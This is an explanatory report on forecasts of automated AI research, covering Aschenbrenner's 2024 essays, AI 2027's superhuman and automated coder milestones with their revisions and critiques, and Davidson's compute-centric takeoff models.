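# Coding Progress in Forecasts of Automated AI Research: AI 2027's Superhuman Coder and Rival Views

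## What is being forecast, and Aschenbrenner's argument of 2024

AI research and development is the work of building and improving AI systems. Much of it is writing software, which language models now do too. Several forecasts published since 2024 therefore predict that AI that can do the coding will speed up AI research, and that faster research will produce better AI, which will speed up research again. The forecasters disagree about when AI will take over the coding completely, how much faster research will then go, and how far a shortage of computing power for experiments will hold it back.

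*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems already write most of the code inside the companies that build them. It describes the rest of the process as a loop in which AI enlarges the effective research workforce, and that workforce builds AI that enlarges it further. Improved software can be used almost at once, whereas better chips need years of manufacturing and construction. Most of the debate therefore concerns a software intelligence explosion, meaning accelerating progress driven by better algorithms without more computing hardware. How much automated coding speeds up the rest of the loop depends on how much of AI research is coding.

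### Coding and the rest of research

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, divide AI research and development into choosing ideas, designing experiments (which includes writing and debugging their code), running them, and analysing the results. Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn faster if it saw its training data in a different order. Writing the program that reorders the data and trains two small models for comparison is coding. Deciding that the idea is worth a week's work, choosing how small the test models can be, and judging whether a slight gain would hold at full scale are other kinds of research work. In *When AI builds itself*, the AI developer Anthropic similarly distinguishes engineering (code, infrastructure, overseeing training runs) from research.

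The line matters because the time spent on other work limits how much faster coding can speed up research. Thomas Kwa of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses half as a working figure for the share of research time spent on coding, which is roughly the median answer of the people Kwa asked (Kwa 2026). A project with one week of coding and one week of other work takes two weeks. It would still take one week if the code appeared instantly, so infinitely fast coding at most doubles the pace.

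That ceiling follows from assuming that every experiment needs the same amount of other work, however easy code becomes to produce. Kwa also works through a less strict assumption, which economists call a Cobb-Douglas production function, where more code can partly substitute for thought. For example, a researcher who can quickly test ten variants doesn't need to reason as carefully about which one to test. If coding takes half of research time, research output then grows with the square root of code output, without a ceiling.

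| Speedup in coding | Research speedup, other work a strict bottleneck | Research speedup, softer assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 times | 1.4 times |
| 8 times | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| 30 times | 1.9 times | 5.5 times |
| Unlimited | 2 times | Unlimited |

The choice of assumption hardly matters for a modest speedup. For a thirtyfold speedup, the two answers differ by a factor of almost three, so a forecast about very fast coders depends heavily on what the forecasters believe about everything other than coding. Kwa considers the strict version too pessimistic. It implies that total code output could also at most double, but Anthropic's has risen by far more, although some of the added code may be wordy or barely useful.

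### What forecasters measure

The most cited measure is the *time horizon*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI should complete at a stated success rate, such as 50% or 80%. An AI with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours, however long the AI itself takes. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They estimated a horizon of around 110 minutes for the best models of early 2025 and found that the figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) gives error bars of about a factor of two in each direction, and found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when the task involves operating a computer by sight.

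*Coding uplift* is the factor by which AI speeds up human engineers' coding work. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, and an uplift of 2 means engineers code twice as fast. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind AI 2027, now prefers uplift to the time horizon for forecasting when coding will be fully automated, because nobody knows which time horizon, if any, would correspond to full automation.

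The *pace of progress* is how fast AI capabilities improve compared with an earlier period. It rises less than coding uplift because coding is only part of a researcher's job, and researchers' labour is only one of the two main inputs to progress, along with computing power. In Kwa's worked case, eight times as much code makes a researcher 2.8 times as productive. Kwa then applies the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's rule of thumb, which gives labour slightly more weight than computing power, and calculates that progress becomes only about 1.8 times as fast. Under that rule, researchers must become 3.5 times as productive for progress to double. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a guess of about five times. All these conversions are estimates, and small changes in them change forecasts considerably.

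*Effective compute* multiplies the computing power used in training by the gains from better algorithms. If a new method reaches the same performance with a tenth of the computation, effective compute rises tenfold, even with no new chips. The AI Futures Project points out that "the same performance" depends on an agreed test, and that a single number for training compute has become a questionable measure of what a model can do.

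*Research taste*, finally, is skill at choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures one part of it, the design and interpretation of experiments on a given problem. The model under test only proposes experiments and reads the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model and human expert, does the programming. If the expert needs 20 hours of processor time to reach a score and the model needs 10, the model has twice the expert's taste on this measure. Better taste therefore allows more progress with the same computing power. The best model tested, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, scored 2.3 times the expert baseline (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The score covers only seven of the benchmark's eight tasks, because the model refused to do the other one. Jaffe and Sherburn also deliberately made the tasks easy to verify.

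### Counting orders of magnitude

Leopold Aschenbrenner set out the best-known early version of the argument in *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*, a series of essays published in June 2024. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, OpenAI fired him in April 2024, and he went on to launch an investment fund for artificial general intelligence (AGI) together with the 165-page series. By AGI he means a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, and in the opening essay, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, he calls its arrival by 2027 "strikingly plausible".

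Aschenbrenner counts orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, in effective compute. The computing power behind leading models had grown by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold, and algorithms had improved at about the same rate. Between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, the raw computing power behind OpenAI's models grew 3,000 to 10,000 times, and better algorithms added a further factor of 10 to 100. For the four years after GPT-4, he expected another three to six orders of magnitude, with a best guess of about five, or 100,000 times. Extending his two trends gives four. A fifth would require something more, such as the computing cluster costing $100 billion or more that he thought plausible by the end of 2027.

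To this he adds "unhobbling", his term for changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as training it on human feedback, letting it reason step by step, and giving it tools. He notes that such changes had raised the performance of the same underlying GPT-4 model on one set of METR's tasks from 5% to nearly 40%. He expected the largest gain to come from longer thinking. Models in 2024 could usefully spend hundreds of tokens (words or word fragments) on a problem, which he equates with a few minutes of human thought. Millions of tokens would correspond to months. A chatbot that could think for that long, use a computer, and absorb a company's documents as a new employee does would become something like a remote colleague.

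The growth in computing power is well documented. The trend in algorithmic progress is supported by nine years of data in image recognition, but the data for language models are weaker because the leading companies had stopped publishing their gains. Aschenbrenner relies on judgment to predict what another 100,000-fold increase would achieve. He likens GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and infers that a second jump of the same size should reach or pass the level of experts with doctorates. These comparisons don't rest on a measured scale, and a researcher's job includes much that school exams don't test.

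Aschenbrenner was also guessing that companies would get round a shortage of data with synthetic data and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), though he granted "a very real chance" that progress would stall. Meta's Llama 3 had already trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, and simple deduplication left only about 30 trillion in Common Crawl, a large public copy of the web. Another reason he expected AGI this decade is that spending on AI cannot keep multiplying once a cluster costs a noticeable share of national income, and the easy gains from specialised chips will run out. If the current burst of growth does not reach AGI within five to ten years, he wrote, AGI might be a long way off.

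### A hundred million researchers

The next essay, *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, considers what a company would do with such a system. Aschenbrenner describes an AI researcher's job as reading the literature, thinking of questions, implementing experiments, interpreting the results and starting again. All of this happens on a computer, so automating it would not have to wait for robots and laboratories. He adds that several of the field's great advances were simple, including correcting a mistake in how researchers had balanced model size against data.

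Aschenbrenner estimated how many copies a leading company could run. By 2027 it might have the equivalent of tens of millions of Nvidia A100 chips, each costing about $1 an hour to run. At GPT-4 Turbo's 2024 price, a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens, so the whole fleet could produce about a trillion tokens an hour. A person thinking at 100 tokens a minute gets through 6,000 an hour, so the fleet's output would equal that of roughly 200 million people, or 100 million if half the chips were reserved for experiments. The company could also run fewer copies faster, such as about a million at 100 times human speed.

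The calculation treats a retail price as a measure of cost and assumes that far more capable models will cost no more per token. Aschenbrenner offers it to show plausibility and says the exact figures matter little. Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that a single developer in 2026 could run the equivalent of "at least millions" of top researchers, assuming expert-level AI at today's running costs. That is well below 100 million but far more than the thousands of people the companies employ.

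He then supposes that a millionfold increase in research effort would make algorithmic progress ten times as fast. At half an order of magnitude a year, human researchers would take a decade to gain five orders of magnitude, and automated researchers would do it in a year or less. That gain equals the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, but it would start from systems as good as human experts. Aschenbrenner takes the annual rate from the trend, while the factor of ten is his own judgment of what so many researchers could do, which he calls conservative.

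### The bottlenecks he raised himself

Aschenbrenner thinks the main obstacle is limited computing power for experiments. The new researchers would share the machines that a few hundred people had used before, and might spend their days waiting for results. He therefore claims a tenfold acceleration, not a millionfold one. He argues that much can be learned from small experiments. The inventors of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, trained the original on eight processors in a few days. More efficient algorithms would also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. Automated researchers could check code exhaustively before running it and predict many results without a test. Colleagues at AI companies told him that avoiding bugs and low-value experiments would save three to ten times the computing power on most projects. A tenfold saving would account for his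 whole estimate, but if the saving were only threefold, much of the gain would have to come from better intuition.

Aschenbrenner says the best counterargument came from a friend, James Bradbury, who argued that tens of thousands of academic machine-learning researchers contribute little to progress at the frontier, presumably because they lack computing power. Aschenbrenner replies that far fewer of them are of comparable quality, that most had not been working on language models, and that outsiders do not know which problems matter inside the companies. He also cites a rumour that Google DeepMind had much more computing power for experiments than OpenAI but did not pull far ahead. These replies weaken Bradbury's example, but they include no estimate of how much limited computing power would slow research, which Tom Davidson and others have since tried to model formally.

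The second obstacle is the long tail of tasks that resist automation. If AI does 70% of a job, the remaining 30% soon limits the overall speed, which is the reasoning behind the half-of-research-time calculation. Aschenbrenner agrees but argues that the tail would cause a delay of a couple of years at most. In his slower timetable, a "proto-automated-engineer" speeds work up by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026 or 2027, systems a year later do more than 90% of research and at least triple the pace, and the tenfold pace arrives in 2028 or 2029. He extrapolates from how quickly earlier limitations were overcome, and gives no evidence on how hard the last tenth of research would be to automate.

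Ideas also get harder to find as a field matures, so extra researchers might only keep progress at its old rate. Aschenbrenner, who had done research in economics, roughly estimates that algorithms had improved about a hundredfold in four years, while the quality-adjusted research staff of a leading company had grown perhaps tenfold. If a hundredfold improvement yields a hundred times as much automated research effort, and the next hundredfold needs only ten times as much, each improvement provides more than enough effort for the next. Even if it did not, he argues, a one-off millionfold increase in effort would improve algorithms by several orders of magnitude before returns diminished.

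The estimate attributes the whole improvement to people. On Aschenbrenner's own trend, training compute also grew about a hundredfold in those four years, and if computing power for experiments grew with it, that growth explains some of the improvement. Researchers limited to a fixed stock of chips would not have that help, so the third objection partly repeats the first. The fallback argument is stronger because it requires only a very large initial workforce and some room for better algorithms. Aschenbrenner thinks a further five orders of magnitude of algorithmic improvement is likely to be possible, because the previous decade produced about that much.

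Aschenbrenner forecasts the automated researcher directly, without a separate milestone for coding. He did expect AI to code better than the best engineers while it still had weaknesses in other areas. But his loose timetable includes the proto-automated engineer only as a stage, with no test for when AI has reached it. AI 2027 provided such a test a year later with its superhuman coder.

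## The superhuman coder in AI 2027: definition, forecast, criticism and revisions

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its coding in March 2027 and reaches superintelligence within the year. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines the superhuman coder, the milestone that starts this sequence, and estimates when a leading company will reach it.

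### What the definition covers

A company has a superhuman coder when 5% of its computing power could run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent completing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The speed refers to finished tasks, not to how quickly an agent writes or "thinks". A company with 100 research engineers would have to be able to run 3,000 agents, each finishing in a day what takes its best engineer six working weeks. The agents must also be able to code in every researcher's area of expertise.

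The definition covers implementing experiments, but not thinking of them or deciding which to run first. Lifland and Jurkovic guess that the first superhuman coder will have at least the research taste of a median researcher at a leading company, but they do not require it, so a forecast of when the superhuman coder will arrive does not tell us when research will be automated.

### Two ways of estimating the date

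The simpler method, time-horizon extension, continues METR's trend until the horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder. It starts from 15 minutes, the 80% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in March 2025. METR's seven-month doubling time had fallen to about 3.5 months from 2024 onward, and the forecasters chose 4.5 months.

They disagreed much more about the horizon a superhuman coder needs. Lifland thought an AI that reliably completes six-month tasks in real work could automate large coding projects. He raised this to ten years on METR's scale because METR's tasks come with clearer feedback than real work, and because the people METR timed were often not experts and did not know the code. Jurkovic chose 1.5 months, partly because those same people achieved a horizon of only about 90 minutes when METR scored them the way it scores an AI. Both then added about four months for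 making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one month because companies have better models internally than in public.

The other method, benchmarks-and-gaps, starts with RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research engineering tasks, such as writing training scripts and making code run faster. Lifland and Jurkovic count RE-Bench as saturated when an AI averages 1.5 on five of its seven tasks, roughly what they think the best human could score in eight hours. The best AI score at the time was about 0.6. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores, projected that AI would reach 1.5 in 2026, and then adjusted that date by judgment.

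An AI that saturates RE-Bench has still only shown that it can write short, self-contained programs with an automatic score to guide it. The forecasters therefore listed what separates such a system from a superhuman coder, and estimated how many months of progress, at the 2024 rate, each gap would take. These are their median estimates:

| What the AI must still manage | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
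|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take a person about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Work without tests or detailed instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| A leading company's own specialised projects | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| The required cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, contributed its own estimates. Simple sums of the columns come to about 43, 33 and 75 months. The simulation gives shorter times than these sums because it assumes that increasingly capable AI speeds up research. Lifland and Jurkovic had useful data for the time-horizon and cost gaps but estimated the others much less rigorously. Lifland's 80% range for working without feedback runs from less than a month to almost four years.

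The forecasters also gave an overall judgment that took into account factors outside both methods. The table shows the median year from each forecast for the superhuman coder, with the 80% range in brackets.

| Forecast of April 2025 | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon extension | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | None |
| Benchmarks-and-gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
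| Overall judgment | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

None of the overall medians is 2027. That year was among the most likely single years in every model-based forecast, but the distributions have long tails, so most of the probability could lie later. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says the scenario's timetable was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028. Several newspapers later reported that the AI Futures Project had postponed a confident prediction. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the project replies that it was never confident of 2027, and that some articles had compared an old most likely year with a new median.

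### How the assumed curve drives the result

The time-horizon method calculates how long the starting horizon of 15 minutes would take to grow to Lifland's ten work-years. Ten work-years are about 20,000 hours, or 80,000 times the starting horizon, which takes 16.3 doublings. If each doubling takes 4.5 months, the total is about 73 months, which leads to 2031. Lifland gave this steady growth a 45% probability. He gave another 45% to *superexponential* growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, so the first three take 4.5, 4.05 and about 3.6 months. The total is then about 37 months, which leads to 2028. He gave the remaining 10% to growth in which each doubling takes longer than the last.

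Intervals that shrink by a constant percentage add up to a finite total, here 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite by the end of 2028.

| Horizon required | Doublings | Steady growth | Superexponential growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 work-months (Jurkovic) | 9.9 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 work-years (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1,200 work-years (top of Lifland's range) | 23.2 | 104 months | 41 months |
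| No upper limit | Unlimited | Never | 45 months |

Lifland's requirement is about 80 times Jurkovic's. That difference adds 28 months under steady growth but only eight under superexponential growth.

These calculations leave out the assumption that AI speeds up its own development before coding is fully automated. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which compares the original model with its successor, reports that adding this assumption to Lifland's median inputs gives September 2028 under steady growth and January 2027 under superexponential growth. Together, the assumptions of AI speedup and superexponential growth bring the date forward by more than four years, but little data supported either.

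In June 2025 a physicist who writes online as titotal published a long critique of the model, objecting that the superexponential curve lacked a strong theoretical justification and did not fit past data well. The 45-month limit depends only on the first doubling time and the rate of shrinkage, so a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would reach infinity just as soon as a horizon of 15 minutes. When titotal ran the model backwards from 2025, the results matched METR's earlier measurements poorly and contradicted the forecasters' estimates of how much AI had already helped researchers. Many other curves fit the same few measurements and lead to very different dates.

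The AI Futures Project's full reply, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, defends the curve on two grounds. First, METR measures tasks by how long they take people, so an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. Second, longer tasks depend more on general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, which should carry over from a one-year project to a two-year project. On the 15 nanoseconds, the reply argues that a much weaker AI should also start with a longer doubling time, because the ease of the next doubling depends on what the AI can already do. The project now thinks 45% was too low a probability for superexponential growth.

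These arguments make some eventual acceleration likely, but they do not establish when it starts or how strong it is, and the difference between a 2028 and a 2031 forecast depends on both. Lifland's intuition is that substantial acceleration begins at horizons of weeks to months, and he accepts that the formula is too aggressive at shorter horizons. The authors agree with titotal that past data cannot settle the question, and they rely mainly on the conceptual arguments.

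They also conceded that their original argument for the curve was underdeveloped, that a supporting claim in a footnote was wrong, and that titotal's backward run had exposed an error in the code. The model started with AI making algorithmic progress 1.1 times as fast, and Lifland expected a superhuman coder to make it 8.5 times as fast. He intended the speedup halfway there to be 1.87, which comes from averaging the *gains* of 0.1 and 7.5 on a logarithmic scale and adding 1. The code instead averaged 1.1 and 8.5, which gave 3.06, so the simulated AI sped up research far too much too early. Run backwards, the code also implied that earlier AI had slowed research down.

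Correcting this error moved the median by about nine months. Together with other corrections, many of them prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, it moved Lifland's time-horizon median from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The superexponential curve now fits METR's past measurements better, though the AI Futures Project attributes much of that to luck. The steady curve fits the earliest measurements worse.

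The authors later found a separate error in the graph on the AI 2027 website. titotal had already complained that its curve did not come from the model. The error made the curve rise faster during 2025 than most of the model's runs did, but it did not affect the forecast dates.

### Why FutureSearch expected a later date

FutureSearch also used the benchmarks-and-gaps method. Its estimate for reaching month-long tasks was the shortest of the three, but its overall date was later because of the other gaps. Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch says the largest disagreement was about work without ready-made feedback. AI systems learn from software tests, human ratings, and models that imitate those ratings. Schwarz argues that if a task takes a person six months, producing or checking training examples for it may take about as long, and developers cannot easily speed that up.

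Lifland expected skills from easily checked tasks to carry over to vaguer ones. But he also wrote that progress on easily checked tasks had repeatedly surprised him, while its practical effect had been smaller than he expected. That experience supports FutureSearch's view, although it doesn't show that the gap adds 18 months rather than six.

Schwarz also thought that changing 20,000 lines in a 500,000-line codebase was different in kind from writing the small programs in RE-Bench. Teaching an AI to make such changes might require new training methods and artificial examples, which take time to get right. FutureSearch expected the price per token to fall about tenfold a year, whereas Lifland and Jurkovic had started from an estimate of about fiftyfold. Schwarz thought coordination was the most likely of the difficulties nobody had listed. Even for a single task, a team of agents must choose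 an approach, divide the work and combine the results.

### From superhuman coder to automated coder

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both methods with a single model and adopted a weaker main milestone, the *automated coder*. A company has one when it would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the model, agents running on 5% of the company's computing power must match what its current human coders would produce without AI. They need not be 30 times as numerous or 30 times as fast. An automated coder should therefore arrive before a superhuman coder, and their dates are not directly comparable.

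To compare the two models directly, the group also used the new one to forecast when the superhuman coder would arrive. Lifland's median inputs gave December 2031, five years later than the superexponential version of the old model. About two of those years came from expecting less help from AI before coding is fully automated. The old model had ignored diminishing returns to research. Three other changes each added about a year: new estimates of the time-horizon trend and other inputs, slower expected growth in computing power and staff, and counting the computing power that experiments need, which the old model had left out. The AI Futures Project says that better modelling changed its views more than new evidence did.

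The forecast still depended on the shape of the curve. When Kokotajlo assumed steady rather than superexponential growth and kept his other inputs the same, his date for the automated coder moved five years later, to 2034.

New evidence influenced the next revision more. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR had published revised measurements showing a faster trend, and models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had kept to that trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder needs, from three years to one. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings his forecast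 forward by about six months.

### Forecasting from coding uplift

In August 2026 the group added two ways to date the automated coder without a required time horizon. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue, and the other, which the group weights most heavily, extrapolates coding uplift. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives a simple version of the uplift calculation with Kokotajlo's median inputs. He puts present uplift at 2, a gain of 1 over working without AI. An automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20, a gain of 19. If the gain doubles every five months, it reaches 19 after about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, in May 2028.

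This result depends more on the trend's speed than on where it starts and ends. If present uplift were only 1.5, the gain would need one more doubling, and the date would be five months later. An uplift of 32 at the automated coder, the full model's median, would add three or four months. If the gain doubled every ten months, the wait would double to 42 months. Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time is a judgment based largely on surveys of Anthropic's staff.

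The full model also allows the doubling time to shrink as AI takes over more kinds of coding task. After adjustments for what the model leaves out, the three forecasters arrived at these dates for the automated coder:

| Forecast of August 2026 | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
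| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland's date is later partly because he allows for undiscovered mistakes in the model and for a shortage of training data. He was similarly cautious in April 2025, when he put the superhuman coder in 2030 although his preferred model gave December 2028, and he now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. All three forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a government slowdown would make the real dates later.

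Kokotajlo found that uplift, revenue and time horizons all led to similar dates, which made him slightly more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three separate measurements would be, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods and already had dates in mind. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that this may have biased its choices, although the forecasters tried not to look at the results before choosing.

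### Comparing AI 2027 with events

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimated in February that the quantities it forecast were changing at about 65% of the predicted speed. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, was 74.5% by mid-2025, well short of the predicted rise from 72% to 85%.

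METR's 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the April 2025 model in which the superhuman coder arrives on the scenario's schedule. It grew only 0.66 times as fast as projected in the faulty graph on the website. The trend has so far been consistent with a 2027 arrival, though this does not establish how long a time horizon full automation requires.

By August the group's overall grade had risen to between 70% and 90%, depending on which metrics it counted and how it combined them. A grade of 75% would imply that the automated coder arrives in mid-2027, earlier than all three forecasters' medians.

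AI's uplift to software research lagged far behind the other metrics. A critic on the blog Second Thoughts pointed out that the group's own grade for uplift was only 17%, and argued that this was the most important part of the forecast. A scenario about AI accelerating its own development could be right about revenue and benchmarks but wrong about the acceleration.

Kokotajlo replied in the comments that the group had overestimated uplift at the scenario's starting point in April 2025. Its estimates for the end of that year were close to what it had originally assumed for the beginning, but in his view uplift had since grown about as fast as expected. Lifland also attributed the low grade mostly to this revision of the starting level. He described the 17% as a measure of pace, not of the amount of uplift, but he also worded it as progress being "17% slower", which would be a much smaller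 shortfall.

If Kokotajlo is right, a lower starting level of uplift pushes the forecast back by only a few months for each halving of the gain. But his answer depends on knowing how fast uplift has grown, and Lifland notes that nobody can observe uplift directly. The group misjudged the level of uplift in 2025, and since August 2026 it has given uplift more weight than any other measure in forecasting when the automated coder will arrive.

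## Davidson's takeoff models and the dispute over computing power

Once AI does all the coding, people will still have to choose the experiments, and the experiments will still need processors. A forecaster who expects superintelligence to follow quickly must believe that AI will soon take over the rest of research, and that many more researchers can make much faster progress with the same chips. Tom Davidson, now at the research organisation Forethought, has modelled both developments.

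### From a fifth of cognitive work to all of it

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) asks how long takeoff will last, defining it as the time between AI being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks and being able to automate all of them. He weights tasks by their economic value in 2020. He counts a task as automatable once companies could profitably hand it to AI within a year and there is enough computing power to run all the AI copies needed. AI 2027 measures takeoff from the superhuman coder to superintelligence, so the two takeoff lengths are not comparable.

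The model estimates how long takeoff will last by dividing a distance by a speed. The distance is how much more effective compute it takes to train an AI that can do every task than one that can do a fifth of them. Davidson's best guess is 10,000 times as much, though he finds anything from ten times to 100 million times plausible. The speed is how fast effective compute grows in the largest training run, which depends on better algorithms, cheaper computation and higher spending. Davidson expects it to grow by about half an order of magnitude a year without help from AI, so a 10,000-fold increase, or four orders of magnitude, would take about eight years.

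A fuller simulation that includes more of the obstacles to human investment lengthens this to 12 years. Letting AI do a growing share of the research on software and chips then shortens it to five years. Davidson also runs the model many times with inputs drawn from his ranges. The median is 2.9 years, with a 10% chance of less than 0.8 years and a 10% chance of more than 12.5. For tasks within AI research, the median is longer, 4.3 years, because AI probably starts on them earlier. By the time AI can do a fifth of general work, it may already do most AI research.

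The distance is the weakest part of the calculation, since Davidson's plausible range for it spans seven orders of magnitude. The framework also assumes that scaling up and improving current methods will be enough, and it leaves out data shortages and delays in putting AI to use. Davidson said little about what would happen after full automation, but he guessed that superintelligence would follow within a year. He reasoned that algorithms were already doubling in efficiency about once a year, and that AI would multiply research effort on software more than tenfold. His later work at Forethought examines the step from full automation to superintelligence.

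### When software does the research

The question is whether progress can keep accelerating with a fixed stock of hardware. The core of the model is one equation:

growth rate of A = E^λ × A^(−β)

*A* is the level of software, so doubling *A* means getting twice as much out of the same chips. *E* is research effort. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps, and is below 1 if researchers working in parallel get in each other's way. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder improvements become as researchers use up the easy ones. Their ratio, r = λ/β, is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research effort.

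While people do the research, *E* grows only as fast as companies hire. Once AI does it, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so *E* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate then becomes A^(λ−β), which increases over time only if r is above 1.

If λ is 1, an r of 2 means that β is 0.5. Each doubling of *A* then multiplies the growth rate by the square root of 2, so the next doubling takes 0.71 times as long. An r of 0.8 means that β is 1.25, and each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, a thousandfold improvement takes about 20 months at r = 2, five years at r = 1, and over 12 years at r = 0.8.

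The outcome therefore depends on r, which researchers have to infer from history. When both software and research effort grow steadily, r is the growth rate of software divided by that of effort. Aschenbrenner's rough growth figures, 100 times for algorithms and 10 times for staff, imply an r of 2. If computing power for experiments also grew 100 times and mattered as much as staff, total research effort grew about 32 times and r is about 1.33. In a software intelligence explosion, only the labour half of that effort grows, so the relevant figure is half of that, or 0.67. The same history can therefore imply acceleration or a slowdown, depending on how one counts computing power.

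Published estimates do not settle whether r is above 1. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) describes 2024 work by Ege Erdil and colleagues, who found that r could be above 1, though their evidence was imperfect and varied by field. Davidson considers returns to software research "comfortably good enough" for an explosion if computing power sets no hard limit.

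### The stages of AI 2027's takeoff

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) start from a superhuman coder in March 2027 and assume no growth in training compute. They estimate how long human researchers alone would need to get from each stage to the next, and how much AI would speed them up. A multiplier of 5 means a week of work with AI improves algorithms as much as five weeks without it.

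| Stage | Median date (80% range) | Human-only time to next stage | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | 19 years | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher, vastly better than the best human | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | 95 years | 250 |
| Superintelligence at every cognitive task | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | None | 2,000 |

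Lifland told AXRP that this forecast helped to determine the spacing of the milestones in the scenario.

The superhuman coder's multiplier of 5 is much lower than its coding speed would suggest. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that coding gets about 100 times faster, rather than 30, because the agents also outnumber human coders. They suppose that the rest of research hardly speeds up. If coding takes half of research time, Kwa's strict assumption would give a speedup of 2 and his softer one would give 10, so their guess of 5 lies between them.

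A similar ceiling applies at every level of partial automation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a formula for research's maximum speedup while people still do some of the tasks, even if the AI has unlimited effective compute. If the tasks substitute for one another fairly poorly (an elasticity of 0.5, a measure explained below), automating half of them lets research reach at most four times the output of people working alone. The limit is higher than two because people move all their time to the remaining tasks. It rises to 100 times with 90% of tasks automated and 10,000 times with 99%. The step from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher is important because automating the last few tasks raises the limit so much.

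Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher, or very close to one. They give a 25% chance that it lacks only the right training exercises, which human engineers could build in about two years. They give a 30% chance that the training would also need much more effective compute, and a 30% chance that the missing skill is a scientific problem, such as learning from fewer examples. They estimate that humans would need about five years in either of these last two cases. The overall median is four human years, which would shrink to ten months at a constant multiplier of 5 and two months at 25. Their simulation, in which the multiplier rises along the way, gives about four months, while FutureSearch's forecasters expected nearly seven.

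All these figures are judgments, and the later ones are hardly constrained. The 80% range for the time humans alone would need to get from the second-to-last stage to the last runs from 2.4 years to a million years. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model replaced this forecast too. In November 2026, after METR assessed the speedup at Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected the superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).

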